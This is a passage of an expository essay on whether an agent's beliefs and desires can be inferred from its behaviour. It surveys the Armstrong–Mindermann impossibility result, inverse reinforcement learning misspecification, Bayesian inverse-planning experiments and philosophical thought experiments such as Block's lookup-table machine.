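3. We can therefore start from the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is, and obtain all three degenerate pairs by adding a few instructions.

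Suppose the shortest program that produces a compatible pair has a million characters and the extra instructions take 200. Then each degenerate pair has a program of at most 1,000,200 characters, so preferring simplicity gives us almost no reason to reject it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also show that we can reverse any compatible pair while adding very little complexity. We put a minus sign in front of every reward and add an instruction to the planner to reverse the signs again before it starts. The new pair produces the same behaviour. On this interpretation, the woman loves getting wet, usually acts against that preference by taking an umbrella, and gets what she wants only when the phone rings. The program for this interpretation is just a few characters longer than the program for the sensible one.

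Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. We could count the time a program takes as well as its length, but the planner that ignores rewards takes about as long as the policy. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone would still allow a reward of 0 for everything, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone would still allow one that just picks the greatest immediate reward. We could require the two to be equally complex, but then we could use one degenerate pair for half of the situations and another for the rest.

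### How much of this is proved

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Every reward function fits any behaviour under some planner | Proved |
| The degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any compatible pair | Proved for any programming language in which the extra instructions are short |
| The reverse of any compatible pair is about as simple as the pair itself | Proved on the same condition |
| The pair that people would consider reasonable is noticeably more complex than the simplest one | Argued informally |

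The condition about languages matters because the length of a program depends on the language. We could invent a language in which the character 0 stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair takes a million characters. People haven't agreed on a definition of a reasonable language, but ordinary ones can express the extra instructions briefly.

Armstrong and Mindermann give three reasons for the claim they don't prove. First, people's biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to get such details right. Second, people disagree about what is rational. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices were rational in problems like Allais's, the answers differed, and some people changed their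 minds after hearing an argument. So anyone who describes a reasonable planner has to make decisions that the policy doesn't settle. Third, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method of working out desires from behaviour.

These reasons show that the reasonable pair is complicated, but the proof also needs it to be more complicated than the degenerate pairs. The woman's policy is complicated too, and the shortest program for it might store what she wants and how she thinks, then calculate what she will do. In that case, the shortest program for each degenerate pair would probably contain the reasonable pair and be slightly longer than the program for the reasonable pair alone. Similarly, we could describe the universe with a single law that lists everything that ever happens, but a much shorter program may generate the same list from a few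 short equations and a starting point.

Armstrong and Mindermann's best evidence is that a reasonable pair implies how far each of the woman's choices falls short of the best one, information that the degenerate pairs lack. If no short program can extract that information from the policy, the reasonable pair must be longer than the degenerate ones. Nobody has ruled out such a program, so the claim remains a conjecture. But the reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false, because simplicity would then favour the sensible interpretation over its opposite by only a few characters.

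### Simplicity on the inside

Simplicity may be more useful if we apply it to the mechanism that produces behaviour. An account of the woman's brain has to fit her brain activity as well as her actions. Suppose the simplest such account includes one part that changes when she hears a forecast and another that ranks getting soaked below a dry walk. A degenerate pair leaves these parts out, so it would describe her brain poorly even though it predicts her actions perfectly.

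We would still have to decide which parts to call beliefs and desires, as with Alice's programs. The brain may not divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. Even if it does, we could reintroduce the minus signs by how we label the parts. Someone could say that the part we call the reward function ranks outcomes in the reverse of her order of preference, and that the rest of her brain works against her wishes.

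### Credence as a third unknown

The theorem is about preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann mention false beliefs as one of the human limitations that make behaviour hard to interpret, but their model has no separate place for what an agent believes. We can extend the argument to belief by taking the agent's credences out of the planner:

act = planner(credences, utilities)

The extension is not in their paper, but the trivial proof still works. For any credences and any utilities, some planner ignores both and produces the behaviour we observe. Even with more ordinary planners, behaviour on a single morning can fit different combinations of planner, credences and utilities. As before, let p be the woman's credence in rain and c the disutility of getting wet, and let carrying the umbrella have a disutility of 1.

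| Planner | p | c | Expected utility of taking it | Expected utility of leaving it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the greatest expected utility | 0.2 | 4 | −1 | −0.8 | Leaves it |
| Picks the greatest expected utility | 0.8 | 1 | −1 | −0.8 | Leaves it |
| Picks the smallest expected utility | 0.8 | 4 | −1 | −3.2 | Leaves it |

If the neighbour knows that c is 4 and sees her leave the umbrella, he can infer that her credence in rain is at most 0.25 if she is a maximiser, as before, but at least 0.25 if she is a minimiser. So if he doesn't know which she is, he learns nothing about her credence.

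Reversing the signs of both the planner and the utilities leaves the woman's credences unchanged, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument doesn't directly apply to beliefs. But a similar argument does. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.8, and her planner uses her credence in a dry day wherever a maximiser would use her credence in rain. If c is 4, she calculates 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and leaves her umbrella. If she also revises her credences the wrong way round, so that a black cloud makes her more confident of a dry day, she will make the same choices as the doubter whatever evidence she gets. This interpretation is only a few words longer than the ordinary one. Zynda's agent, who subtracts 1 from each degree of belief before using it, is a milder example.

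### Assumptions that restore an answer

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that if we assume enough about the planner or the reward function, we can still infer the rest. They call such assumptions normative because the assumptions include a view of what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare the problem to David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. For beliefs, Lewis's principle that people mostly believe what their evidence supports is an assumption of this kind. It rules out the woman who grows more confident of a dry day whenever she sees a black cloud.

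People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Since behaviour and simplicity aren't enough to produce this agreement, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They also point out that people disagree about rationality, which seems to conflict with this, but both can be true. Nobody thinks the woman secretly loves getting wet, but people may well disagree about whether she forgot her umbrella or didn't care enough to go back for it. Shared assumptions help explain why people reach the same answer, but they do less to show that the answer is right.

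How much we can infer depends on what we assume. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who is still finding out what is best for her, such as a viewer working out which films she likes. An observer sees what she watches but not how much she enjoys it. They compare two assumptions:

- If her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn which choice is best. All he has to do is guess that it is whatever she chose last. But he can't learn how good the other choices are. A viewer who ends up watching only thrillers may like comedies nearly as much, or may loathe them.
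- If she comes to choose by the softmax rule, the observer can also learn how much better one choice is than another. Suppose she settles into watching thrillers 60 percent of the time, comedies 30 percent and romances 10 percent. With the version of the rule used above, a thriller is worth ln 2, or about 0.69, more to her than a comedy, and a comedy is worth ln 3, or about 1.10, more than a romance.

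Her mistakes are what make the softmax viewer informative. By sometimes choosing a comedy, she shows how close it comes to a thriller.

Even assuming that an agent is perfectly rational doesn't reveal everything it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study agents that maximise expected utility, have utilities the observer can see, and are right about what their acts lead to in familiar conditions. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure varies. Someone then proposes to use it on patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two sets of beliefs fit everything the observer has seen:

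| | Chance that treatment 0 works with the second drug | Chance that treatment 1 works with the second drug |
|---|---|---|
| One possible set of beliefs | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Another possible set of beliefs | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The system would choose treatment 1 if it had the first set and treatment 0 if it had the second, and the observer can't tell which it has. In this case he could find out by watching it treat the new patients, since he doesn't yet know its whole policy. But Bellot and colleagues also prove that, however much he sees in familiar conditions, he can learn almost nothing about some of the system's beliefs about what would have happened, such as whether a patient would have done equally well as a member of another social group. Unless he assumes something about how the utilities he sees relate to the system's real ones, he can't even predict which treatment it would choose for the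 new patients.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Any planner we assume for real people will be at least slightly wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a small mistake about the planner can lead to a large mistake about what people want. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour.) They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the two rank all policies in the same order, and they regard 0.5 as very large.

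One theorem covers planners, such as softmax, in which small changes in reward cause only small changes in behaviour. Under any such planner, two reward functions can be almost as far apart as possible and still produce nearly the same behaviour. Suppose we estimate that a man chooses tea over coffee 50.1 percent of the time. Softmax then implies that he slightly prefers tea. If the true figure is 49.9 percent, he slightly prefers coffee, so an error of 0.2 percentage points reverses the preference we infer.

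Skalse and Abate also consider the discount factor, which is how much an agent values a reward one step away compared with the same reward now. They show that if we get it even slightly wrong, we cannot guarantee an error below 0.5. Suppose a woman's real discount factor is 0.9 per day and we assume 0.91. Some of the reward functions that fit her behaviour may then include an extra reward of 91 when she checks into a hotel and an extra loss of 100 when she checks out the next day. At 0.91 these cancel exactly, so we can scale both up as much as we like without changing the behaviour we predict. At her real factor of 0.9, they add up to a gain of 1. If we multiply both by 10,000, the gain is 10,000, and we have attributed to her an overwhelming desire to stay in hotels.

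They prove a similar result for the probabilities that acts lead to particular outcomes. The agent in these models plans with those probabilities, so they serve as its beliefs about what its acts will do. A slight mistake about what someone believes can therefore lead to a large mistake about what she wants.

All these results concern guarantees, so they describe the worst case. Skalse and Abate suggest that we might avoid some of these results by excluding strange reward functions in advance, provided we don't exclude the true one. Typical errors may also be more manageable. Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites an empirical study by Chan and colleagues, who found that a wrong planner can cause large errors about rewards but that these errors can shrink as the planner improves.

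The theorems don't cover how a slightly wrong planner or utility affects an inference about belief. The umbrella example suggests that the effect depends on the kind of mistake. If the neighbour knows that the woman is a maximiser but thinks c is 4.4 when it is really 4, he will infer from the umbrella in the hall that her credence in rain is at most 0.23, when the correct bound is 0.25.

A mistake about how noisy her choices are can do more damage. Skalse and Abate show that such a mistake is harmless when we infer preferences with the softmax rule, because it changes how far apart the inferred rewards are but not their order. The same mistake can distort the credences we infer. Suppose the neighbour knows that c is 4, and that on mornings when the woman has the same evidence, she leaves her umbrella 73 percent of the time. He uses a version of the softmax rule that multiplies every expected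 utility by a number β, so that a higher β means fewer mistakes. He will infer that her credence in rain is about 0.001 if he sets β to 1, 0.13 if he sets it to 2, and 0.19 if he sets it to 4.

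## Statistical methods that allow for error

The neighbour can list the credences the woman might have, rather than solve for a single one, then work out how likely she would be to leave the umbrella given each and see which her behaviour supports. Cognitive scientists call this inverse planning. The observer assumes a model of how beliefs and desires produce acts, including mistaken ones, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the beliefs and desires from the acts. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof still applies, since behaviour alone can't justify the model. But once the observer has assumed a model, he can work out how strongly an act supports a belief.

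### From the act back to the belief

The usual model of mistakes is again the softmax rule, with β setting how strongly it favours better acts:

P(act) = e^(β × EU(act)) / Σ e^(β × EU(a))

The sum runs over every act a available to the agent. If β is 0, she picks at random. β can be interpreted only if the utilities have a fixed unit, because doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling β. Here the unit is the disutility of carrying the umbrella.

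Suppose the neighbour knows that a soaking has a disutility of 4 for the woman. Before she comes out, he thinks it equally likely that her credence in rain, p, is 0.8 and that it is 0.2. Taking the umbrella has expected utility −1 and leaving it −4p, so the rule gives

P(leaves it) = 1 / (1 + e^(β × (4p − 1))).

She leaves it. Since the two credences were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule simplifies to

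P(p was 0.8, given that she left it) = P(leaves it if p is 0.8) / (P(leaves it if p is 0.8) + P(leaves it if p is 0.2)).

| β | Chance of leaving it if p is 0.8 | Chance of leaving it if p is 0.2 | Probability that she expected rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.000017 | 0.73 | 0.00002 |

With β at 0.2 the neighbour has learned very little, and with β at 5 he is practically certain that she doubted it would rain. He saw the same act and started from the same opinions in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the error rate he assumed. His prior opinion also matters, but less as β rises. If a forecast of heavy rain had led him to start with odds of nine to one that she expected rain, he would end up giving that a probability of 0.62 with β at 1, and only 0.0002 with β at 5.

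The kind of mistake he assumes can matter even more than the rate. Under the softmax rule serious mistakes are very rare, but people forget things that matter a great deal to them. Suppose he assumes that she forgets her umbrella one morning in ten and otherwise does what is best. She had a 0.1 chance of leaving it if her credence in rain was 0.8, the same as under the softmax rule with β at 1, and was certain to leave it if her credence was 0.2. The probability that she expected rain is then 0.1/1.1, or 0.09, which is not far from the 0.15 given by the softmax rule.

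If she now has a laptop in her bag, a soaking has a disutility of 20, and she should take the umbrella whether her credence in rain is 0.2 or 0.8. If she still leaves it, the softmax rule with β = 1 gives a probability of about 0.000006 that she expected rain, because going without the umbrella would be a far worse mistake at 0.8 than at 0.2. The forgetting model gives 0.5. Under that model, she must have overlooked the umbrella whatever she believed, so he learns nothing about her credence from her leaving it.

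### The food trucks

Inverse planning can also handle longer behaviour, in which the agent learns along the way. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, showed people animations of a student looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot from his office, but a building hides the far spot. In one animation he walks past the Korean truck and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and walks back to the Korean one. Although no Mexican truck appears, people judged that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building.

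The model reaches the same conclusion by trying many combinations of credences and utilities. For each combination, it assumes that the student revises his credences according to what comes into view, loses a little utility with every step, and chooses his moves by the softmax rule. It then gives more probability to the combinations that make his actual path more likely. A weaker belief combined with a stronger desire can still explain the same path. If going to look lowers his utility by 20 and he values Mexican food at 40 more than Korean, the trip is worthwhile only if his credence that the truck is there is above 0.5. If he values it at 80 more, his credence only needs to be above 0.25. Baker and colleagues call the problem "fundamentally ill-posed" for this reason, and the model handles it by reporting an average over all the combinations, weighted by their probability.

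Sixteen people rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had thought was in the far spot. The researchers compared these ratings with the output of the full model and of two cut-down versions. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) later gave a fuller analysis, apparently of the same experiment. It added a competing model that leaves out the student's mental states and predicts the ratings from cues such as whether he is moving towards a truck. The figures below are correlations with people's ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

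| Model | Analysis | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2011 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 2011 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Student never learns from what he sees | 2011 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Full model | 2017 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Movement cues only | 2017 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The full model clearly does better on desires. The movement cues do about as well on beliefs, though their predictions mostly fall into two clumps while people's ratings are more finely graded. So this experiment gives only modest support to the idea that people attribute beliefs by inverse planning.

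A second experiment in the 2017 paper provides stronger evidence for the full model. Its 176 participants knew that the agent preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, but couldn't see where the three carts were or whether the first two were open. They had to infer the locations from the agent's route. The full model had a correlation of 0.91 with their answers, compared with 0.61 for the movement cues. However, the participants were judging where the carts were, not what the agent believed.

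Neither experiment shows much about how people interpret serious mistakes. In five of the original 78 scenarios, the student took a route round the building that was longer than another route with the same view, so no beliefs or desires could make it the best choice. These scenarios produced most of the model's largest misses in 2011, and the 2017 analysis left them out.

### Mistakes with a pattern

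The softmax rule treats mistakes as random, but many real mistakes are systematic. An observer who uses a model with only random error will therefore tend to conclude that a smoker who wants to quit simply likes smoking. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* adds false beliefs and temptation to the model. Evans and colleagues represent temptation by dividing the utility of an outcome d days away by 1 + kd. If k is 1, $100 in 30 days counts for 100/31, or 3.2, and $110 in 31 days counts for 110/32, or 3.4, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, the $100 is available immediately and counts for 100, while the $110 is still a day away and counts for 55, so the agent takes the $100.

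A naive agent doesn't foresee this change in its preferences. It sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and gives in to temptation when it gets there. A sophisticated agent with the same tastes foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it. The observer jointly infers the agent's utilities, credences, k, amount of random error and type. For example, if a naive agent ends up in the donut shop, the café must be worth more to it than the donuts, or it would not have headed that way, but not enough more for it to resist them.

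If the longer route also passes a closed noodle shop, another possible explanation is that the agent wanted noodles and falsely believed the shop was open. The inferences about belief and desire then depend on each other. The route is good evidence that the agent likes noodles if it was confident the shop was open, but no evidence either way if it knew the shop was closed.

In one experiment, 120 people saw these routes after learning that the agent knew the area and had preferred the café before. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that mentioned giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another, 50 people saw an agent choose donuts twice and the café once, and said which it preferred. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54 percent of the people said it did. The figures are close, but the margin of error is 7 points, so 54 percent is also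 compatible with an even split, and the result mainly shows that people don't just count choices.

Other mistakes come from not thinking far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that looks for a plan until it has examined a limited number of possibilities. The agent then follows the most promising partial plan it has found, and plans again when that runs out. The limit varies randomly each time it plans. In the paper's main test, the agent moves through a maze to reach one of three gems, and each key opens only one door. An agent that wants the blue gem may use its only key on the first door in the way, without noticing that it needed to collect two more keys first. It then can't reach the gem, and an observer who assumed good planning would have to conclude that it wanted something else.

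Eight people watched ten such runs, six of which involved a detour or a failure, and said which gem they thought the agent was after. Their answers correlated at 0.89 with those of the limited-planning model and at 0.51 with those of a model that used softmax errors. When an agent turned round and went back for a second key, people changed their guess to a different gem, and so did the limited-planning model. The softmax model was slower to switch because it treats retracing one's steps as a fairly likely random error. Eight people are too few to settle much, and the model infers goals, not beliefs. But limited planning could also explain why someone like Oscar, the safety engineer, missed a remote consequence of what he knew.

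An agent's mistakes can even reveal preferences that rational behaviour would hide, provided the observer knows what kind of mistakes they are. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes an agent near a dangerous hole with rewards beyond it. A rational agent backs away whichever reward it prefers, but an over-optimistic one takes the risk and heads for the reward it values more, so the observer learns which one it prefers.

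### Which beliefs people mention

At any moment an agent has countless beliefs, and an observer mentions only a few of them. Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, give the example of Sally, who has lost her keys and is emptying her fruit basket. She believes that she owns a fruit basket, but anyone asked what she is thinking would say she believes the keys might be in it. To find out how people choose, they showed 41 participants 18 scenes from a game in which a player searches boxes for keys. After each scene, participants ranked three statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to use them. The researchers then tried to predict the rankings from three properties of a statement:

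- Its accuracy is how probable it is that the player has the belief, given what the player has done.
- Its informativity is how much it would tell a listener who can see the game but has drawn no conclusions from the player's moves.
- Its causal relevance depends on whether the player would have moved differently without the belief, and would have moved the same way with it.

Causal relevance alone had a correlation of 0.81 with people's rankings, compared with 0.36 for accuracy, 0.43 for informativity, and 0.68 for accuracy and informativity together. This suggests that among plausible beliefs, people pick the ones that would explain what they have just seen. The researchers deliberately made all the statements plausible, so the low figure for accuracy doesn't mean that people are happy to say false things about others.

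If people do this generally, they may tend to overlook beliefs that don't lead to the appropriate act. The forgetful walker's belief that it would rain played no part in her leaving without an umbrella. Someone who saw her go would find "she thinks it will stay dry" a better explanation, though that isn't what she thinks. The experiment didn't test this, because its model assumes that the player usually makes good choices. In one scene, the player skipped a nearer box and went to one further away. The model gave a low score to the statement that the player thought the key was in one of those two boxes, because a rational player would have tried the nearer one first. People ranked the statement differently.

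### Whether the judges are right

A high correlation in these experiments shows that a model attributes attitudes much as people do, but not that either is right, because the student in the food-truck study was a shape on a screen and had no beliefs. Baker and colleagues also chose β to fit the participants' ratings, so their 2017 value of 2.5 measures how error-prone people take others to be. A neighbour who used it to interpret a real woman's behaviour would be assuming that she is as error-prone as people take others to be.

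Observers may overestimate how well people plan. The 2017 paper suggests that people may plan efficiently when walking to get food, and that observers may then judge them correctly but go on assuming good planning where people plan badly. It adds that this could explain why demonstrations of irrational choice are so surprising. If the paper is right, a model that matched human judges perfectly would reproduce their mistake. Evans and colleagues also say that the field needs a standard other than human judgement.

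Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly met this need by testing their method on people with known goals. Five people each completed 30 runs. Three-quarters of the way through a run, the method ranked the right goal first 79 percent of the time in the gem maze and 73 percent of the time in a game where players stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. Tests with simulated players showed that accuracy depends heavily on the assumed planner. The method was right 87 percent of the time when the players estimated their distance from the goal in the way it assumed, and 43 percent when they used a cruder estimate, though cruder players also behave more randomly, which makes their goals harder to infer. A similar test for beliefs would require researchers to fix people's beliefs in advance, for instance by telling some players that a door was locked.

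### Learning the mistakes instead of assuming them

A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to explain the problem with assuming random error. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier than they did, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming random error gives us no reason to favour the first explanation. We favour it because we know that people underestimate how long things take. But nobody has a full list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn how people plan from their behaviour.

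Since that is impossible without further assumptions, the researchers assumed that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that they knew what the agent wanted in some of the tasks, or that it was close to rational. The simulated agents moved around small mazes in which some squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents gave in to temptation, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some were over- or underconfident that their moves would succeed. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the agent's planning, then searched for the rewards that would make the network behave as the agent had. They scored the result by calculating how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards instead of the true ones.

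| Assumption about the agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| It is perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| It follows the softmax rule | 79.7% |
| Planner learned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Planner learned, starting from a rational one | 86.4% |
| Planner learned, with no starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but only when the learning had a starting point. The version without one inferred almost nothing about what the agents wanted, yet it predicted their moves in new mazes better than the other versions. It predicted 72.4 percent of the perfectly rational agent's moves correctly, compared with 63.6 percent for the version that started from a rational planner. Accurate predictions are therefore not enough to justify an interpretation of an agent's behaviour.

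Shah and colleagues were not very encouraged by their results. The neural network planned imperfectly, and this lowered the score by more than learning the biases raised it. For the perfectly rational agent, an exact planner scored 98.1 percent, while the network that had learned from known rewards scored 86.9 percent.

Their planner also mixes false beliefs with other mistakes. An overconfident agent overestimates how likely its moves are to succeed. This is a false belief, but the method treats it as part of how the agent plans. To measure how often the woman forgets her umbrella, instead of guessing one morning in ten, the neighbour would need mornings when he already knew that she expected rain and minded getting wet. He might use mornings when she had complained to him about the forecast, but he would then have to assume that she is no more forgetful on the mornings when she says nothing.

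### One system, many consistent readings

All these methods select from a researcher's list of possible beliefs. Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl, Simon McGregor and others, inspired by Dennett's intentional stance, have asked which beliefs we could consistently attribute to a system at all. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) defines when the internal states of a physical system may count as credences. We assign a set of credences to each state and choose a model of how the hidden facts produce the signals the system receives. This interpretation is consistent if, whenever a signal moves the system into a new state, the credences assigned to that state are the ones Bayes' rule requires.

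In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) also attribute a goal to the system. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters. The system must now also do what would best serve the goal, given the credences we have attributed to it. Whether an interpretation is consistent depends only on the system, so it would stay consistent even if we moved the system to an environment where the attributed beliefs were false.

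An imaginary awning controller shows how much freedom this leaves. Every morning a sensor reports "wet" or "dry". The controller has a dial that goes up by one after a "wet" and down by one after a "dry", and it opens the awning when the dial is at 2 or above. At least three readings are consistent:

| | Doubling reading | Tripling reading | Reversed reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it believes about "wet" reports | Twice as likely in a rainy season as in a dry one | Three times as likely in a rainy season | Twice as likely in a dry season |
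| Odds on a rainy season when the dial is at n | 2ⁿ to 1 | 3ⁿ to 1 | 1 to 2ⁿ |
| Credence in a rainy season when the dial is at 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| When it wants the awning open | In a rainy season | In a rainy season | In a dry season |
| How bad opening it wrongly is, compared with closing it wrongly | Three times as bad | Five times as bad | Three times as bad |

In each column, "dry" reports favour the other kind of season to the same degree. The doubling and tripling readings differ in the same way as the doubter and the hardy walker, with a change in credence offsetting a change in utility. We know everything about how the controller works, but that doesn't help us choose between the two readings.

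If we look only at behaviour, we have even more freedom in which beliefs and goals we attribute. McGregor and colleagues, who count an agent as succeeding if a certain event happens at least once, showed that every system fits a trivial combination of beliefs and goal, in which it believes that nothing it does affects its chances. If a system never acts at random, its behaviour is also the only best choice under another combination, in which it believes that doing anything else would leave it no chance of success. On this reading, the woman leaves her umbrella behind when the phone rings because she thinks she would otherwise lose everything. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an attribution would ever be useful, but they do not yet have a measure of which attributions are better.

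The framework also shows how sensible behaviour can suggest a belief that the agent lacks. Suppose a student's only aim is to pass an exam at least once, and she has credence 0.9 that she passed it in May. Her choices now can affect that aim only if she failed, so she spends the summer revising for the September resit. She behaves just as she would if she were sure she had failed. The theory lets us attribute either belief to her, as long as we adjust what counts as success to fit.

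In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) allow for limited agents by asking whether a system does as well as any other in some restricted class, such as systems with no memory. Their example is a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle. A driver has to take the second of two exits that look the same, but can't remember whether he has already passed one. He will leave too early if he always turns off, and miss both exits if he never does. He does best by tossing a coin at each exit, which gives him a one in four chance of taking the right one. An observer who didn't know about his memory might attribute his behaviour to random error, or conclude that he didn't care where he went.

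This approach might also suit the forgetful walker. Leaving her umbrella behind on some mornings may be the best that anyone with her memory and a ringing phone could do. But we would need evidence of her limits other than the fact that she leaves it. If we compare her only with agents who behave exactly as she does, she does as well as any of them, whatever we say she believes and wants.

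## Whether there is a real belief behind the behaviour

The neighbour sees very little of what the forgetful walker does. Suppose instead that he knew everything she would do and say in any circumstances. A familiar argument in the philosophy of mind concludes that even this would not settle what she believes:

1. Two agents could share every behavioural disposition and still differ in what they believe.
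2. If they could, the facts about how an agent would behave do not settle what it believes.
3. So nothing in behaviour settles what an agent believes.

The second step only explains what "settle" means, so the argument depends on the first premise. The case of Anna and Bella nearly proves that premise, since they would accept the same bets although their credences in rain are 0.5 and 0.2. But they would answer differently if asked how likely rain was, so they don't share every disposition. Philosophers have therefore imagined more extreme cases.

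### Agents who behave alike

In 1983 Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body with no brain, controlled by a computer on Mars. The computer has a vast but finite list of how a typical human with a given past would respond to a given stimulus, so it can make the body respond to anything as a human would. Peacocke concluded that the body is "just a Martian marionette" and has no beliefs or desires.

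Byrne, in *Interpretivism* (1998), finds this verdict debatable. He thinks our view of the Body's mental life should stay the same if we shrank the computer to the size of a brain and put it inside the Body's skull. The distance to Mars makes the Body look like a puppet, but neither the distance nor the Martians are essential to the story. If we had to rule out a thinking puppeteer, we would first have to find out whether the Martians could think, and they might be puppets of the Venusians.

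Once the computer is inside the skull, the main reason left to doubt that it has real beliefs is that it looks up its responses in a list. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) uses a similar list to argue that two systems could be exactly alike in their actual and potential behaviour although only one of them was intelligent, because they process information differently. Block imagines a machine whose programmers have listed all the possible one-hour typed conversations in which one party replies as an ordinary, sensible person would. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins in the same way and types the next line.

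Nobody could build the machine. Even if people had only ten remarks to choose from at each of 60 turns, the list would need 10⁶⁰ conversations, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. But the premise requires only that such an agent be possible in principle. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Its behaviour does differ from a person's in that it runs out of replies after an hour. But a longer list could cover a human lifetime, so that nobody would observe this difference.

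Block's conclusion is about intelligence, and an agent needs very little intelligence to have a belief. Even a mouse can believe there is cheese in the corner. Still, Block's machine also seems to lack beliefs. A woman who expects rain uses the same information when she answers a question about the weather, brings in the washing and cancels a picnic. The machine has separate entries for "Will it rain?" and "Should I hang out the washing?", and someone could change either without affecting the other.

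Even if the Body and the machine have no beliefs, they aren't examples of two believers who disagree. Hilary Putnam's 1963 example comes closer, although it is about pain. He imagined people who suppress every sign of pain because their ideals require it. In the most extreme version, they also deny being in pain and pretend not to know what the word means. A parallel case for belief would be a woman who is confident it will rain but has resolved to behave, whatever happens, exactly as someone who doubts it would. She leaves her umbrella at home, bets on a dry day, and says it probably won't rain.

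Someone who thinks behaviour settles belief could reply that the deceiver would act differently if she gave up her resolve. But her resolve is itself an attitude, so this reply doesn't explain her belief by behaviour alone. A more troubling problem is that the deceiver must imitate how the doubter responds to evidence. If a black cloud would make the doubter take her umbrella, the deceiver has to work this out and take hers too. She therefore keeps a second set of credences, which responds to evidence and guides everything she does. We can deny that these are her real beliefs only if her expectation of rain still has some effect that nobody sees, such as making her dread the walk.

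In 2007 Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek described a monk who has credences but no preferences. He sits looking at a valley, confident of some things about it and doubtful of others. No bet could reveal his credences. Ramsey's formula for a credence divides one difference in utility by another, and since every outcome has the same utility for the monk, it gives 0/0. If one such monk had a credence of 0.9 in rain and another had 0.1, their choices wouldn't reveal the difference. Asking them wouldn't reveal it either, because answering is an act, and they have no more reason to tell the truth than to lie or stay silent. But someone who cared about nothing might not go on paying attention to the valley, and so might not have credences about it at all.

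The deceiver and the monk make the first premise plausible for unusual agents. Her resolve and his lack of desire block the normal effects of belief. The dispositions of people who generally act on their beliefs might still determine what those beliefs are. Even if behaviour never determined belief, we could still learn about belief from it. Byrne points out that most learning would be impossible if we could learn only what our evidence determines. A wet pavement is good evidence of rain, even though a street-cleaning lorry could have wetted it.

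### Interpretivism and its ideal interpreter

Interpretivists who rely on behaviour and surroundings alone reject the first premise. If two agents in the same surroundings would always behave alike, the best interpretation of one is also the best interpretation of the other. Byrne finds the following claim in Davidson and Dennett:

A person believes p if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would be disposed to attribute the belief that p to her.

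Byrne reads Davidson and Dennett as holding that someone believes something if and only if an ideal interpreter would judge that they do, and that we can know this just by reflecting on what belief is. He compares it to the view that something is morally good if and only if an ideally impartial observer would judge it good. The interpreter is an idealised human being who has unlimited concentration and isn't prone to slips. We can't stipulate that she already knows what the person believes, because that would make the claim trivial. An interpretivist could let her know some facts about what is inside people, such as that someone is a hollow shell under Martian control. But on Byrne's reading, both Davidson and Dennett think she doesn't need to look inside anyone's head.

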